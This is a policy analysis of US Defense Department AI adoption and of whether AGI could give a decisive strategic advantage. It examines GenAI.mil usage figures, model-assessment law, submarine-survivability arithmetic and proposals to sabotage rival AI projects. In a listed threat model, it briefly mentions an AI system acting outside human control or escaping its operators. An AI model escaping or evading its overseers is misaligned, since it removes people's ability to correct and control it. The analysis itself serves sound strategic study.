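Suppose a drone films a vehicle under some trees, and image software marks it as a possible missile launcher. Another sensor has picked up a radio signal from the same place, and an intelligence report from the day before mentions a missile unit nearby. A common system lets a commander see these clues together and decide whether to send another drone, warn nearby troops or attack. Otherwise, three people in three offices might each have one weak clue. In 1992, Krepinevich expected the largest gains to come from this kind of connection between sensors and weapons.

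Feinberg has directed the department to make Maven a program of record, a status that gives a system an established place in the department's long-term plans and budgets. That would protect Maven from losing its funding when its sponsor leaves, as successful experiments often do. It would also give more people a stake in Maven's success.

The War Data Platform is less visible and perhaps more important to the office's other work. It grew out of Advana, which the Pentagon's comptroller started in 2019 to bring incompatible databases together for a financial audit. According to Breaking Defense, people found so many other uses for Advana that they strained the system. In January 2026 Hegseth divided it into three parts: one for financial management, one for general software services, and the War Data Platform for the rest of the department's data.

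An AI agent that plans a shipment of ammunition, for example, needs data on where the trucks are, which ones work and how much fuel each base has. That data may sit in three databases that identify the same truck in different ways. The platform gives developers a standard way to reach it, so they don't have to build a separate connection for every new tool. In July 2026 the department gave Accenture Federal Services an order worth $821 million for much of the work, according to ExecutiveGov.

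GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, gives staff access to large language models. These programs learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. The CDAO listed Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples. At first, staff could use the models only for unclassified work, including sensitive material, but Hegseth wants them available at every level of classification. Users have also built more than 100,000 agents for their own tasks.

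GenAI.mil depends on companies that can refuse the department's terms. Hegseth's strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and it rejected models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its dispute with the department in early 2026 put access to its Claude models, one of the leading families, in doubt. Strict contract terms can therefore conflict with the requirement that the armed forces always have the newest models.

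### What two million users can show

On 23 September 2026 Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil. Before its launch, he said, "maybe 80,000" people had used AI across the department, according to MeriTalk. That would be a 25-fold increase in about nine months, and would mean roughly two-thirds of the three million eligible staff use the platform in a busy week.

The two numbers measure slightly different things. "Up to 2 million" is apparently a weekly peak on one platform, while 80,000 is Stanley's rough guess at everyone who used any kind of AI before. ExecutiveGov gives a lower figure of 1.7 million users, without a clear date. But these differences are too small to explain the growth, which suggests that many people had been willing to use AI but had no convenient way to.

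The number of weekly users measures how widely AI is used. A lieutenant who asks a model to shorten an email counts as one user, and so does a planner who uses it to find a flaw in the defense of an air base. To learn whether uses like the planner's are common, the office would need other evidence, such as hours saved, mistakes avoided or better results in exercises against a skilled opponent.

Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure both usage and the impact on missions, but usage is far easier to count. He also wrote that future funding would depend mainly on these metrics, which gives program managers a reason to raise whichever number they can. A commander can raise the usage figure by telling everyone to log in, even if nothing else improves.

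None of these figures includes information about a rival. An American lead of 2 million users to a hypothetical 200,000 users of similar models in the Chinese armed forces would be much less reassuring if the Chinese users included every air defense crew and missile planner, while most of the Americans were using the models to write memos. An assessor would want to know which tasks each side had given to AI, how well the systems performed under attack, and how quickly each side could replace them.

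The long-run effects of adoption are even harder to measure. Using today's models may prepare the armed forces to use much better ones, because staff will have learned when to trust a model's answer and when to check it. It may also tie procedures and contracts to tools that will be out of date in three years. A weekly count of users can't distinguish between these outcomes.

At the same event, hours before Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States, Stanley argued against calls to slow AI development. "The U.S. tech sector is ahead. It's going to stay ahead," he said. The first claim is a comparison and the second is a forecast, and Marshall's analysts would have wanted to argue about both. Stanley may be right, but the GenAI.mil figures don't support either claim, and the head of an adoption program has an obvious interest in confidence about American technology.

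### Testing whether a model is fit for use

In December 2025, Congress gave the office a harder kind of judgment to make. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the CDAO's head leads a cross-functional team with members from the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the research directorate and other parts of the department.

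The team must write a common framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses, along with guidelines for those it is considering. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, testing, security and ethics, and match the depth of an assessment to the risk of the intended use. A model that sorts invoices, for example, should face fewer tests than one that helps choose targets.

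Congress set a deadline for each stage. The secretary had to establish the team by 1 June 2026 and must name lead organisations for different kinds of AI application by 1 January 2027. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework. The secretary must then assess all major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The team ends on 31 December 2030, and another part of the department takes over its duties.

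This duty is the closest the office comes to assessing AI, but the team judges only whether a model is fit for a particular use. For a model that finds missile launchers in satellite pictures, for example, the team can check how many launchers the model misses, how many fuel trucks it mistakes for launchers, whether it works in snow, and whether an intruder could tamper with it. If the model misses 5 percent of launchers, the team might approve it for alerting analysts but reject it for choosing targets.

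The secretary couldn't learn from these results whether the model changes the balance with China. That depends on how many launchers China has, how quickly it could hide them or build decoys, and whether it has an equally good model for finding American launchers. It also depends on what Chinese leaders would do if they feared losing their missiles. They might disperse them or decide to fire them earlier in a crisis, so a model that passed every test could still leave the United States in more danger. A model that failed the American tests could also matter a great deal if a less cautious rival decided to use it.

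The act's definitions narrow the team's work further. A "major artificial intelligence system" must belong to the department and have at least 500 users a year there, among other conditions. Congress excluded systems that are still only in research or testing. The definition would leave out a Chinese model, an extremely capable American model that a company had not yet released, and a cyber weapon that only forty specialists used, even if that weapon could disable an enemy's command network.

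Congress created the team to help the department evaluate and buy the models it uses, and the team can meet every deadline without examining a foreign program. It may add elements to its framework, so it could ask how an adversary would respond to a system. Its test results could also help an assessor, because scores from several generations of models would show how fast the models were improving at military tasks.

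### Three people for ten jobs

Staffing at the CDAO's Responsible AI Division gives some idea of how much attention the office can spare for careful evaluation. The division builds trust in AI systems through testing and monitoring, and also tries to simplify the rules. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) cites an October 2026 GAO report, which found that only three of the division's ten authorized posts were filled in February 2026. CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was reorganising under its new superiors.

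The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI had 64 tasks, and 29 were incomplete in April 2026. A council where different parts of the department were supposed to discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they had faced problems that more collaboration could have helped with.

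GAO also surveyed officials developing ten AI projects. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story published by the Arizona radio station KJZZ, gives some of the answers. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

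Ten projects are a small sample compared with the 378 uses of AI the department reported in February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage. An official who has identified a risk may also be doing the job well. The staffing figure is harder to discount because it describes the whole division. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing problem and give the council a charter. It had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published the report.

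According to GAO, the department's 2022 plan justifies responsible AI largely as a way to speed adoption, because people use a system more readily when they trust it. The argument is sensible, but it means that even the division most concerned with what could go wrong exists to help the department adopt AI. That division also has seven empty posts, so it is unlikely to take up questions about AGI that nobody has assigned to it.

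### The case for adoption

The best argument for this focus comes from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. His 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, sets out his adoption-capacity theory, which starts from the fact that inventing a new way of fighting does not guarantee benefiting from it, as Britain learned with tanks and aircraft carriers.

Horowitz argued that an armed force needs money and what he called organisational capital, the ability to change how people work, to adopt a major innovation. The cost matters less when civilian industry already makes the underlying technology, because armed forces can buy it without paying for all the research. He looked for organisational capital in forces that define their main task broadly, spend money on experiments and have not had decades to become set in their ways.

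Who gains from an innovation depends partly on whether it requires more money or more organisational change. Rich, established powers can usually adopt an expensive innovation that fits their existing habits, and so keep their lead. If it requires deep changes in organisation, they may fail to adopt it even though they can easily afford it, and a newer or more flexible rival may overtake them.

Commercial AI seems to belong mainly in the second group. Several companies sell capable models, and a rival may be able to copy, buy or steal something nearly as good. The harder work is to clean up data, retrain officers, rewrite procedures and persuade commanders to give up familiar ways of doing things. Some invented numbers show why this could matter more than the quality of the best model. Let a country's military benefit from AI be the capability of its models multiplied by the share of that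 capability its forces can actually use:

United States: 100 × 10% = 10

Rival: 80 × 30% = 24.

The United States has the better models, but the rival gets more than twice the benefit. If American companies improve their models by a fifth, the American benefit rises only to 12. If the armed forces learn to use 40 percent of the existing capability, it rises to 40. On these figures, Hegseth is right to care about adoption rates. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2025 that the Pentagon had been too slow to spread AI, so he thought it risky to lower the CDAO's rank.

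Adoption is also a fairly safe investment when nobody knows how AI will develop. The military would benefit from better data and from officers who understand a model's limits even if AGI never arrives.

### If the change is sudden

The calculation assumes that the two countries' models stay fairly close in capability, so that each side has time to learn from the other. That was true of tanks and carriers between the world wars, but it may not be true of AGI. If an American model reached a capability of 1,000 before the rival could respond, the United States would get a benefit of 100 while using only 10 percent of that capability, and the rival's greater skill at adoption would no longer make up for its weaker models.

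A sufficiently capable system might also make adoption easier by training its own users and writing the software that connects old databases. An office that had planned for slow organisational change might then find much of its work unnecessary.

Some decisive uses of AI might need hardly any adoption. In 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs with one specially trained air unit, while the rest of its armed forces went on fighting as before. If an AI system could find hidden weaknesses in an enemy's command networks, a few dozen operators might be enough to use it, too few to noticeably change the number of weekly users on GenAI.mil.

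Horowitz's theory allows for such cases. He studied nuclear weapons as well as carriers, and he treated the bomb as requiring a great deal of money and science but comparatively little organisational change. How much adoption matters therefore depends on the technology, and the popular version of his argument, that advantage goes to those who absorb a technology rather than those who invent it, is too simple.

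Supporters of the SIO's approach can reply that a sudden advance would make preparation more valuable, because the armed forces could use AGI sooner if they already had secure computers, usable data and a way to install new models within 30 days. That is a strong reply, but Hegseth's 30 days begin when a company releases a model to the public, so the rule does not help with a system that a company or a rival government does not release.

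The reply also does not settle how much the department should spend on adoption compared with other precautions. If progress is gradual, the next billion dollars might be best spent on training and data. If one side could pull far ahead within months, the money might be better spent on protecting American laboratories from theft or hardening command networks against attack by a much more capable AI.

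## Strategically decisive: what would have to be true of AGI

How much a country should spend on preparing for a sudden advance in AI depends on whether AGI would be decisive, a word people use in very different ways. The strictest meaning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that how large a lead is needed depends on the opposition. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, since the United States and Russia can each destroy the other but neither can control what the other does.

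A defense secretary would care about advantages much smaller than the power to remove every other government. If AGI let China win any war over Taiwan, for example, that would have major strategic consequences.

### What "decisive" can mean

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave senators a broader list of dangers, based on a RAND paper he had written with Joel Predd:

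1. AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back in kind.
2. It might shift the balance of power more generally as armed forces adopt it, for example by favouring those who hide over those who search.
3. It might teach people without expertise how to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might act on its own, outside human control.
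5. The race to build it might make countries more likely to fight.

Only wonder weapons and general shifts in power would help one state defeat another. A terrorist who makes a virus with a model's help, or a system that escapes its operators, could do terrible harm without making any government stronger. Mitre thinks what countries believe about AGI could become as important as the technology, so the race could cause a war even if AGI turned out to matter little.

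When people say that AGI would be decisive between great powers, they usually mean one of these claims:

| Claim | What AGI would have to make possible | What the rival would still have |
|---|---|---|
| AGI disarms a nuclear rival | Destroying or blocking nearly every weapon the rival could fire back | Very little |
| AGI wins conventional wars | Beating the rival's forces at a bearable cost | Its nuclear weapons |
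| AGI produces a lead that compounds | Pulling further ahead every year in wealth and science | Its nuclear weapons, and some years in which to respond |

The atomic bomb shows how much these claims can differ. It was decisive against Japan, which had none, and helped the United States end the war within days. But even with a monopoly for the next four years, the United States could not make the Soviet Union give up Eastern Europe, and the bomb did not settle the long rivalry between them.

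The usual argument that AGI would be decisive has four premises: one state gets AGI clearly before its rivals, AGI sharply speeds up that state's military research, the research yields weapons or defenses its forces can use, and all this happens before a rival can copy the technology, steal it or retaliate.

All four must hold, so someone can find each of them likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance of all four is

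0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%.

If four independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent. These numbers are illustrative and cover only one route to dominance. A country might also become dominant slowly, without a sharp acceleration in research.

### One state gets there first

There is some reason to expect a clear leader. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security* (2026), observe that only a few countries produce the most advanced models and that the groups with the most computing power have tended to reach new thresholds first. Models have also tended to improve at mathematics, programming and writing at the same time. If that continues, whoever reaches one important threshold first will probably reach many others first.

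But the same paper notes that many groups are not far behind and that better algorithms have also brought fast progress. A follower who needs less computing power than the leader did can catch up cheaply.

The leader would also probably be a company. The American government would then have to obtain the system from that company, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company may object to the government's terms. The government might not learn for some time that AGI had arrived. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that people will probably accept the existence of superintelligence late and gradually, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence.

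*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, participants found that they had to judge whether the technical claims were true before they could decide anything else. How much time they thought they had depended on what they took "AGI" to mean.

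### Research speeds up sharply

Pruet and colleagues give an example in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old rate. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first goes on patrol, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's life.

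Acceleration also determines how much a short lead matters. Suppose one state gets AGI six months before its rival, and research becomes ten times faster. In those six months the leader does five years' worth of research and the rival does half a year's worth, so the gap is four and a half years. Once the rival has AGI too, it can do that much research in a little over five months, and it would then stay about five months behind. The leader would have to use its advantage almost at once or keep the rival from getting AGI at all.

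It is very uncertain whether a tenfold acceleration is realistic. Pruet and colleagues cite Microsoft's aim of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, but also a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might even slow science down. Researchers may keep a wrong theory too long if a model based on it makes good predictions. Pruet and colleagues think the evidence for acceleration is getting stronger, but concede that there are very few measurements and no sound way to project them forward.

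A simpler objection is that much military research takes place outside a computer. Suppose a new sonar takes ten years to develop. AI does 80 percent of the work a hundred times faster, and the other 20 percent, mostly trials at sea, takes as long as before. The project now takes

10 × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 100) ≈ 2.1 years.

That is about five times faster, even though AI did most of the work a hundred times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not finish the project in less than two years. Supporters of the premise can reply that AGI would find ways to replace sea trials with simulations, or to run many trials at once. That is possible, but the argument then depends most on what share of the work needs the physical world, and this share surely differs between a sonar and a piece of malware.

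### The results become usable weapons

Turning a discovery into a weapon takes many steps. AI has shown some promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though as of February 2026 nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes, so such a material could make it practical to search large areas for submarines. But someone would first have to produce the material in quantity, build it into sensors that survive in salt water, place many of them in the ocean, and connect them to forces able to attack what they find. Each step would give a rival time to notice and respond.

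This is close to the best-known argument against sudden change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which transformed societies, and not as a separate species. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* restates their argument that "speed limits" slow a new capability's effects on the economy. These include building products, changing how organisations work and complying with regulation.

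The argument also applies to armed forces, though less well, because a government that fears defeat can suspend regulations quickly. Hegseth has already set up a board to waive some of them. But retraining a fleet still takes time. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how well those forces absorb it, which is also the central idea of Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory.

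Cyber weapons are the most plausible exception, because they can be made without a factory. Mitre asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could match a million of the world's best programmers "at the touch of a button". A state with such a model might find and exploit weaknesses in enemy networks faster than the enemy could repair them.

Military planning might be another exception. Pruet and colleagues describe situations in which a move looks good for several steps and turns out badly only later. Suppose an army can shorten its supply lines by moving its depots forward, but the new position becomes a trap eight decisions later. A planning system that looks seven decisions ahead recommends the move, and one that looks nine ahead rejects it. A small difference in foresight would then have a large effect, and the side with the better system could set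 such traps on purpose. Planning this far ahead works in games, where the rules are fixed, but in a war, bad information and chance may make the eighth decision impossible to foresee, however good the software.

A rival with worse AI would also have ways to fight back. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and his RAND co-authors (2026) advise the American armed forces to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack, and "mission command", in which commanders set the aim and let subordinates choose the method. Most of these would also help the weaker side. Cheap decoys can occupy even an excellent sensor, and an army whose junior officers can act on their own is harder to paralyse by attacking its headquarters. AGI could quite possibly win some conventional wars quickly, especially against a badly prepared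 opponent, but it is harder to believe that it would do so against every opponent.

### Before the rival copies, steals or retaliates

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, with help from stolen American designs. An AI model may be easier to steal than a bomb, because a thief who copies its files has the working system and needs only enough computers to run it.

Rivals may also work out the leader's secrets for themselves. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it hidden for years. Academic researchers later found it independently. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could make such rediscoveries much faster, which would help a rival that knows what to look for. AI could also help the leader surprise its rivals, since a weapons breakthrough made inside a data centre might be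 nearly invisible from outside. Nobody seems to know whether AI would help the leader or its rivals more.

Retaliation is the most serious obstacle. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make this case in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. Lalwani says deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Striking first is suicidal as long as both sides have this capability.

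They argue that this limits what any other advantage can achieve. The United States is about fifteen times as wealthy as Russia, but it can't dictate what Russia does. Once both sides can destroy each other, the outcome of a dispute depends on which is more willing to risk nuclear war over it. A country defending its own survival will usually accept more risk than one trying to extend its influence.

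To remove this limit, an attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before anyone fires them, cut the links between leaders and launch crews, or shoot down whatever survives. AI might help with all three, for example by combining data from many sensors to track submarines. But the rival can respond, and better software doesn't change the laws of physics. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in a commentary that a nuclear weapon needs no computer and that missiles can work on 1950s technology. The warhead may therefore contain nothing to hack. The communications that carry the order to fire are a better target, although a government can prepare for their loss by giving submarine commanders instructions in advance.

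Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues the opposite, without assuming that AGI could break any law of physics. In the version carried by the Foundation for American Innovation, he suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to a tenth. The country leading in AI could then afford a system large enough to destroy its rival's missiles, and the rival couldn't build countermeasures fast enough.

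Suppose an ocean-wide network of sensors would cost $2 trillion today, more than any government would pay. If the price fell to $200 billion, it would be less than a quarter of one year's American defense budget. The strongest reply is that decoys, missiles and submarines would also become cheaper for anyone with similar tools. Pimpale's argument therefore holds only if the leader keeps a large lead for several years while it builds, and the rival would have strong reason to act during those years.

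### Ten submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a modern arsenal to destroy. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, in International Security, notes that analysts widely believe these submarines are secure. A rough calculation shows how good an attacker would have to be.

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one before it can fire. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is

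0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

At 99 percent each, the chance is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, on average one survives, with enough warheads to destroy many cities. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each.

In each of these attempts, the attacker must detect the submarine, follow it until the moment of attack, get a weapon to it and sink it. If each of these four steps works 97 percent of the time, the whole sequence works only about 89 percent of the time. For the sequence to work 99 percent of the time, each step must work about 99.75 percent of the time.

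The assumption of independence matters as much as the percentages. All ten attempts would probably use the same sensors and software, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the system works nine times out of ten, and then finds and destroys each submarine with a probability of 99 percent. The other time something is badly wrong with it, and the probability is only 9 percent. The average is still

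0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9,

but the chance of destroying all ten rises from 35 to about 81 percent.

A countermeasure can lower the attacker's chance of success just as much. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and so a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten. If one submarine gets a new decoy that lowers the attacker's chance against it to 50 percent, the chance of destroying all ten falls to 46 percent. If the whole fleet instead gets a weaker countermeasure that lowers the chance against each submarine to 80 percent, the chance of destroying all ten falls to about 11 percent.

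| Assumption | Chance that all ten are lost |
|---|---|
| 90% against each, independent | 35% |
| 99% against each, independent | 90% |
| 90% on average, but attempts mostly succeed or fail together | 81% |
| 99% against nine, 50% against one with a new decoy | 46% |
| 80% against each after a fleet-wide countermeasure | 11% |

The defender doesn't have to use the countermeasure before the war. If the attacker thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the defender has secretly prepared the fleet-wide version, its estimate of success drops from 90 to about 74 percent. The attacker can't easily find out, because the defender will hide a countermeasure that works.

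Most large nuclear powers also have weapons on land. If the rival in the example has a hundred mobile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying every launcher and submarine is about 33 percent. The rival might also fire its land-based missiles on warning, before the attack reaches them. Smaller forces are more exposed. A country with only two submarines at sea would lose both 81 percent of the time even at the 90 percent rate.

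These results mostly favour Winter-Levy and Lalwani, but an attacker doesn't always need certainty. A president who thinks nuclear war is about to start anyway may prefer a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy to waiting. And a country that fears such an attack may disperse its missiles or let more officers launch them, which would make an accidental war more likely even if its rival never had the ability to disarm it.

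No AI benchmark supplies any of these inputs. A benchmark measures how often a model correctly answers a fixed set of problems. The probability of sinking a submarine depends on the noise it makes, the water around it, the number of sensors, the skill of both crews and the rival's countermeasures. A model that answers 98 percent of physics questions correctly might help someone design a better sensor, but its score can't replace the 90 percent in the calculation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants in a 2025 meeting at the US Capitol thought existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk more generally. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate research, work independently for long periods or affect military outcomes.

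Exercises against a country's own submarines would be better evidence, but they would still leave the correlation between attempts almost entirely unknown, since nobody has ever tried to find and sink ten hidden submarines at once.

### A lead that compounds

A state with AGI might become dominant without defeating anyone. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled this for RAND with two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have, and some versions add a gap in capital. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use generates data that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. The trailing economy narrows the gaps by copying and investing.

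The result depends on whether feedback or copying is stronger. A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose one country starts with a 10 percent lead. If feedback adds 30 percent to the lead each year and copying removes 10 percent, the lead grows by 20 percent a year and reaches about 62 percent after ten years. If copying removes 40 percent instead, the lead shrinks by 10 percent a year and falls to about 3.5 percent over the same period. Both cases start with the same lead, so an assessor can learn very little from its initial size.

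Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, the economies converged, while in others even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be enough to cause such dominance, but it could also happen without one. The follower did best when it acted early, while the gap was small. It could often delay or avoid dominance that came from investment and wide use of AI, but it could do little about an intelligence explosion once it had begun.

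The model shows that lasting economic dominance is possible, but not how likely it is, because Sytsma had to choose the ranges from which the simulations drew their numbers. He also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably. Both assumptions probably make the leader's growth look faster and smoother than it would be.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. He argues that countries are competing for the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains 10 units from AI and loses 6 to accidents ends up behind one that gains 7 and loses 1. So the country with the better models may not be the one whose lead compounds.

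China may be competing on a different basis. Participants at the Capitol meeting noted that its "AI Plus" strategy stresses using AI throughout existing industries, while American companies talk more about reaching AGI. If wide use provides most of the feedback, China could build an advantage with models that are merely good enough.

An economic lead would also take years to settle a rivalry, and it wouldn't by itself remove the loser's nuclear weapons. But it might eventually pay for the enormous counterforce that Pimpale describes, which is the most plausible connection between the economic and nuclear claims. That possibility gives a follower a reason to worry long before the leader has built anything threatening.

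### Sabotage as the rival's answer

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from that worry. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state can't safely tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival may use the system to dominate everyone else, or may lose control of it and harm everyone. The threatened state will therefore sabotage the project, perhaps first by hacking it and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Because each side knows this, the threat of sabotage should deter both from racing.

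*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. It also proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and similar groups, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

The parallel with nuclear weapons is weakest in what each side can observe. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state that wants to sabotage an AI project at the right moment must know how far the project has progressed, which is hard to see from outside. The state may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or attack a project that was years from success if it acts on suspicion.

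Pruet and colleagues show that a state's incentive to attack depends on how AI capabilities arrive. If AI improves gradually as countries invest more, a state that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would suffer retaliation to avoid a loss it could live with. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, attacking may look less dangerous than waiting. *Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore most convincing to readers who already expect a sudden change. Similarly, participants in RAND's exercises who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

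Chinese leaders may not see AGI as strategically decisive. The experts at the Capitol meeting thought AGI played a fairly limited part in Chinese strategy but saw signs of growing interest at high levels. If Beijing expects little from AGI, the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would be weaker than they suppose.

Other critics object to relying on sabotage even if it works. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr proposes that both sides show restraint, reassure each other and become more resilient, instead of threatening preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States protect its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Under this strategy, the United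 States would not try to win the race or slow it down.

The proposal makes sense under several beliefs about AGI. Resilient networks and harder-to-find missiles would be useful against a wonder weapon, and also if AGI came slowly or never came. But "riding out" AGI assumes that a defense is possible. If someone could build a weapon against which no preparation helped, the strategy would fail in the case that matters most. The Cold War superpowers could test at least some of their confidence by hardening missile silos and counting the other side's warheads, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for AGI.

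### What an assessor would need to know

Anyone trying to decide between these views would need evidence about both the United States and its rival:

- how far apart their best AI systems are, including unreleased ones, and how soon each government could use them
- how much faster AI makes complete military research projects, including the physical trials
- how long each side takes to turn a successful design into enough working weapons
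- how easily each could steal or rediscover the other's advances
- how many nuclear weapons would survive an attack, with estimates of correlated failures and hidden countermeasures
- whether feedback from AI use and investment is widening or narrowing the economic gap
- what each side's leaders believe AGI would do, and what they would risk to stop the other from getting it.

Some of this is measurable. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how much useful AI output each country can produce with its computers, and how quickly a government could redirect that computing power in an emergency. Sytsma recommends watching how fast AI use spreads, how much countries invest in hardware, and how much wide use improves models. In his testimony, Mitre urges the government to experiment with AI and look for possible paths to a wonder weapon. Most of the other evidence would have to come from spies,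 secret exercises and informed guesses about foreign leaders.

Cyber capability offers partial evidence. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues cited AI models' rapid improvement in areas related to cybersecurity as an example of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily capable in a few narrow fields. OpenAI sells such models, so an independent test would be more persuasive. If the finding is right, it makes a cyber wonder weapon more plausible and shows that a dangerous capability could arrive well before AI matches human experts at everything else.

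The finding doesn't show whether a model could stop a rival from launching its missiles. To judge that, an assessor would have to know what software the rival's command network runs, whether an attacker could reach the network from outside, and whether the rival's missile crews could still receive orders by radio or courier. The intrusion would also have to work on the chosen day, possibly months after the attacker found the weakness. Meanwhile, the rival could use similar models to find and fix flaws in its own code, which might make its network harder to attack than before.

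## Mandate: which defense bodies cover part of the question

An assessor would have to gather this evidence from intelligence agencies, military commands and private companies, which are unlikely to pool it unless someone makes them. Several defense bodies have duties that cover part of the work. How useful those duties are depends on what they require and how easily they can lapse.

### How a duty lapses

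Duties set by statute last longest, because only Congress can repeal them. Some have an end date, such as the one assigned to the CDAO's model-assessment team, which closes at the end of 2030. Congress has also passed general acts that ended many old recurring reports at once, and these can leave the text of a requirement in the legal code after it has ended. A secretary can also fail to do what the law requires. Courts rarely let a private citizen sue over a missing report, so members of Congress have to notice the failure and respond by holding hearings or withholding money.

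The department can change a directive at any time without a vote in Congress, and Andrew Marshall's reporting line changed this way at least twice while he held the same job. According to a Department of Defense description of the ONA from about 2000, the department put his office under the National Defense University in 1999, and from September 2000 he reported to the secretary through the Under Secretary for Policy. The 2009 charter had him report directly to the secretary and the deputy secretary. In December 2013 Hagel put him back under the under secretary.

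A tasking ends when the official who requested it gets an answer, or when that official leaves and no one else wants one. Project Meridian, Hegseth's study of future war, is due in 120 days. After that, Musk, Gingrich and Luckey have no duty to check in 2030 whether they were right.

### Six tests

A body with a full mandate to find out whether AGI would be strategically decisive would have a duty that passes six tests:

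1. It covers AGI, including systems that nobody has built yet.
2. It compares the United States with its rivals.
3. It asks how a war or a long rivalry would turn out, as well as who has the better equipment.
4. It looks beyond the five years of the Pentagon's budget plan.
5. It belongs to a body that does not run or buy AI programs.
6. That body reports directly to the secretary.

A body without enough independence or access could still know the answer, but its staff would be less likely to write down an unwelcome one or get it past the officials it embarrassed.

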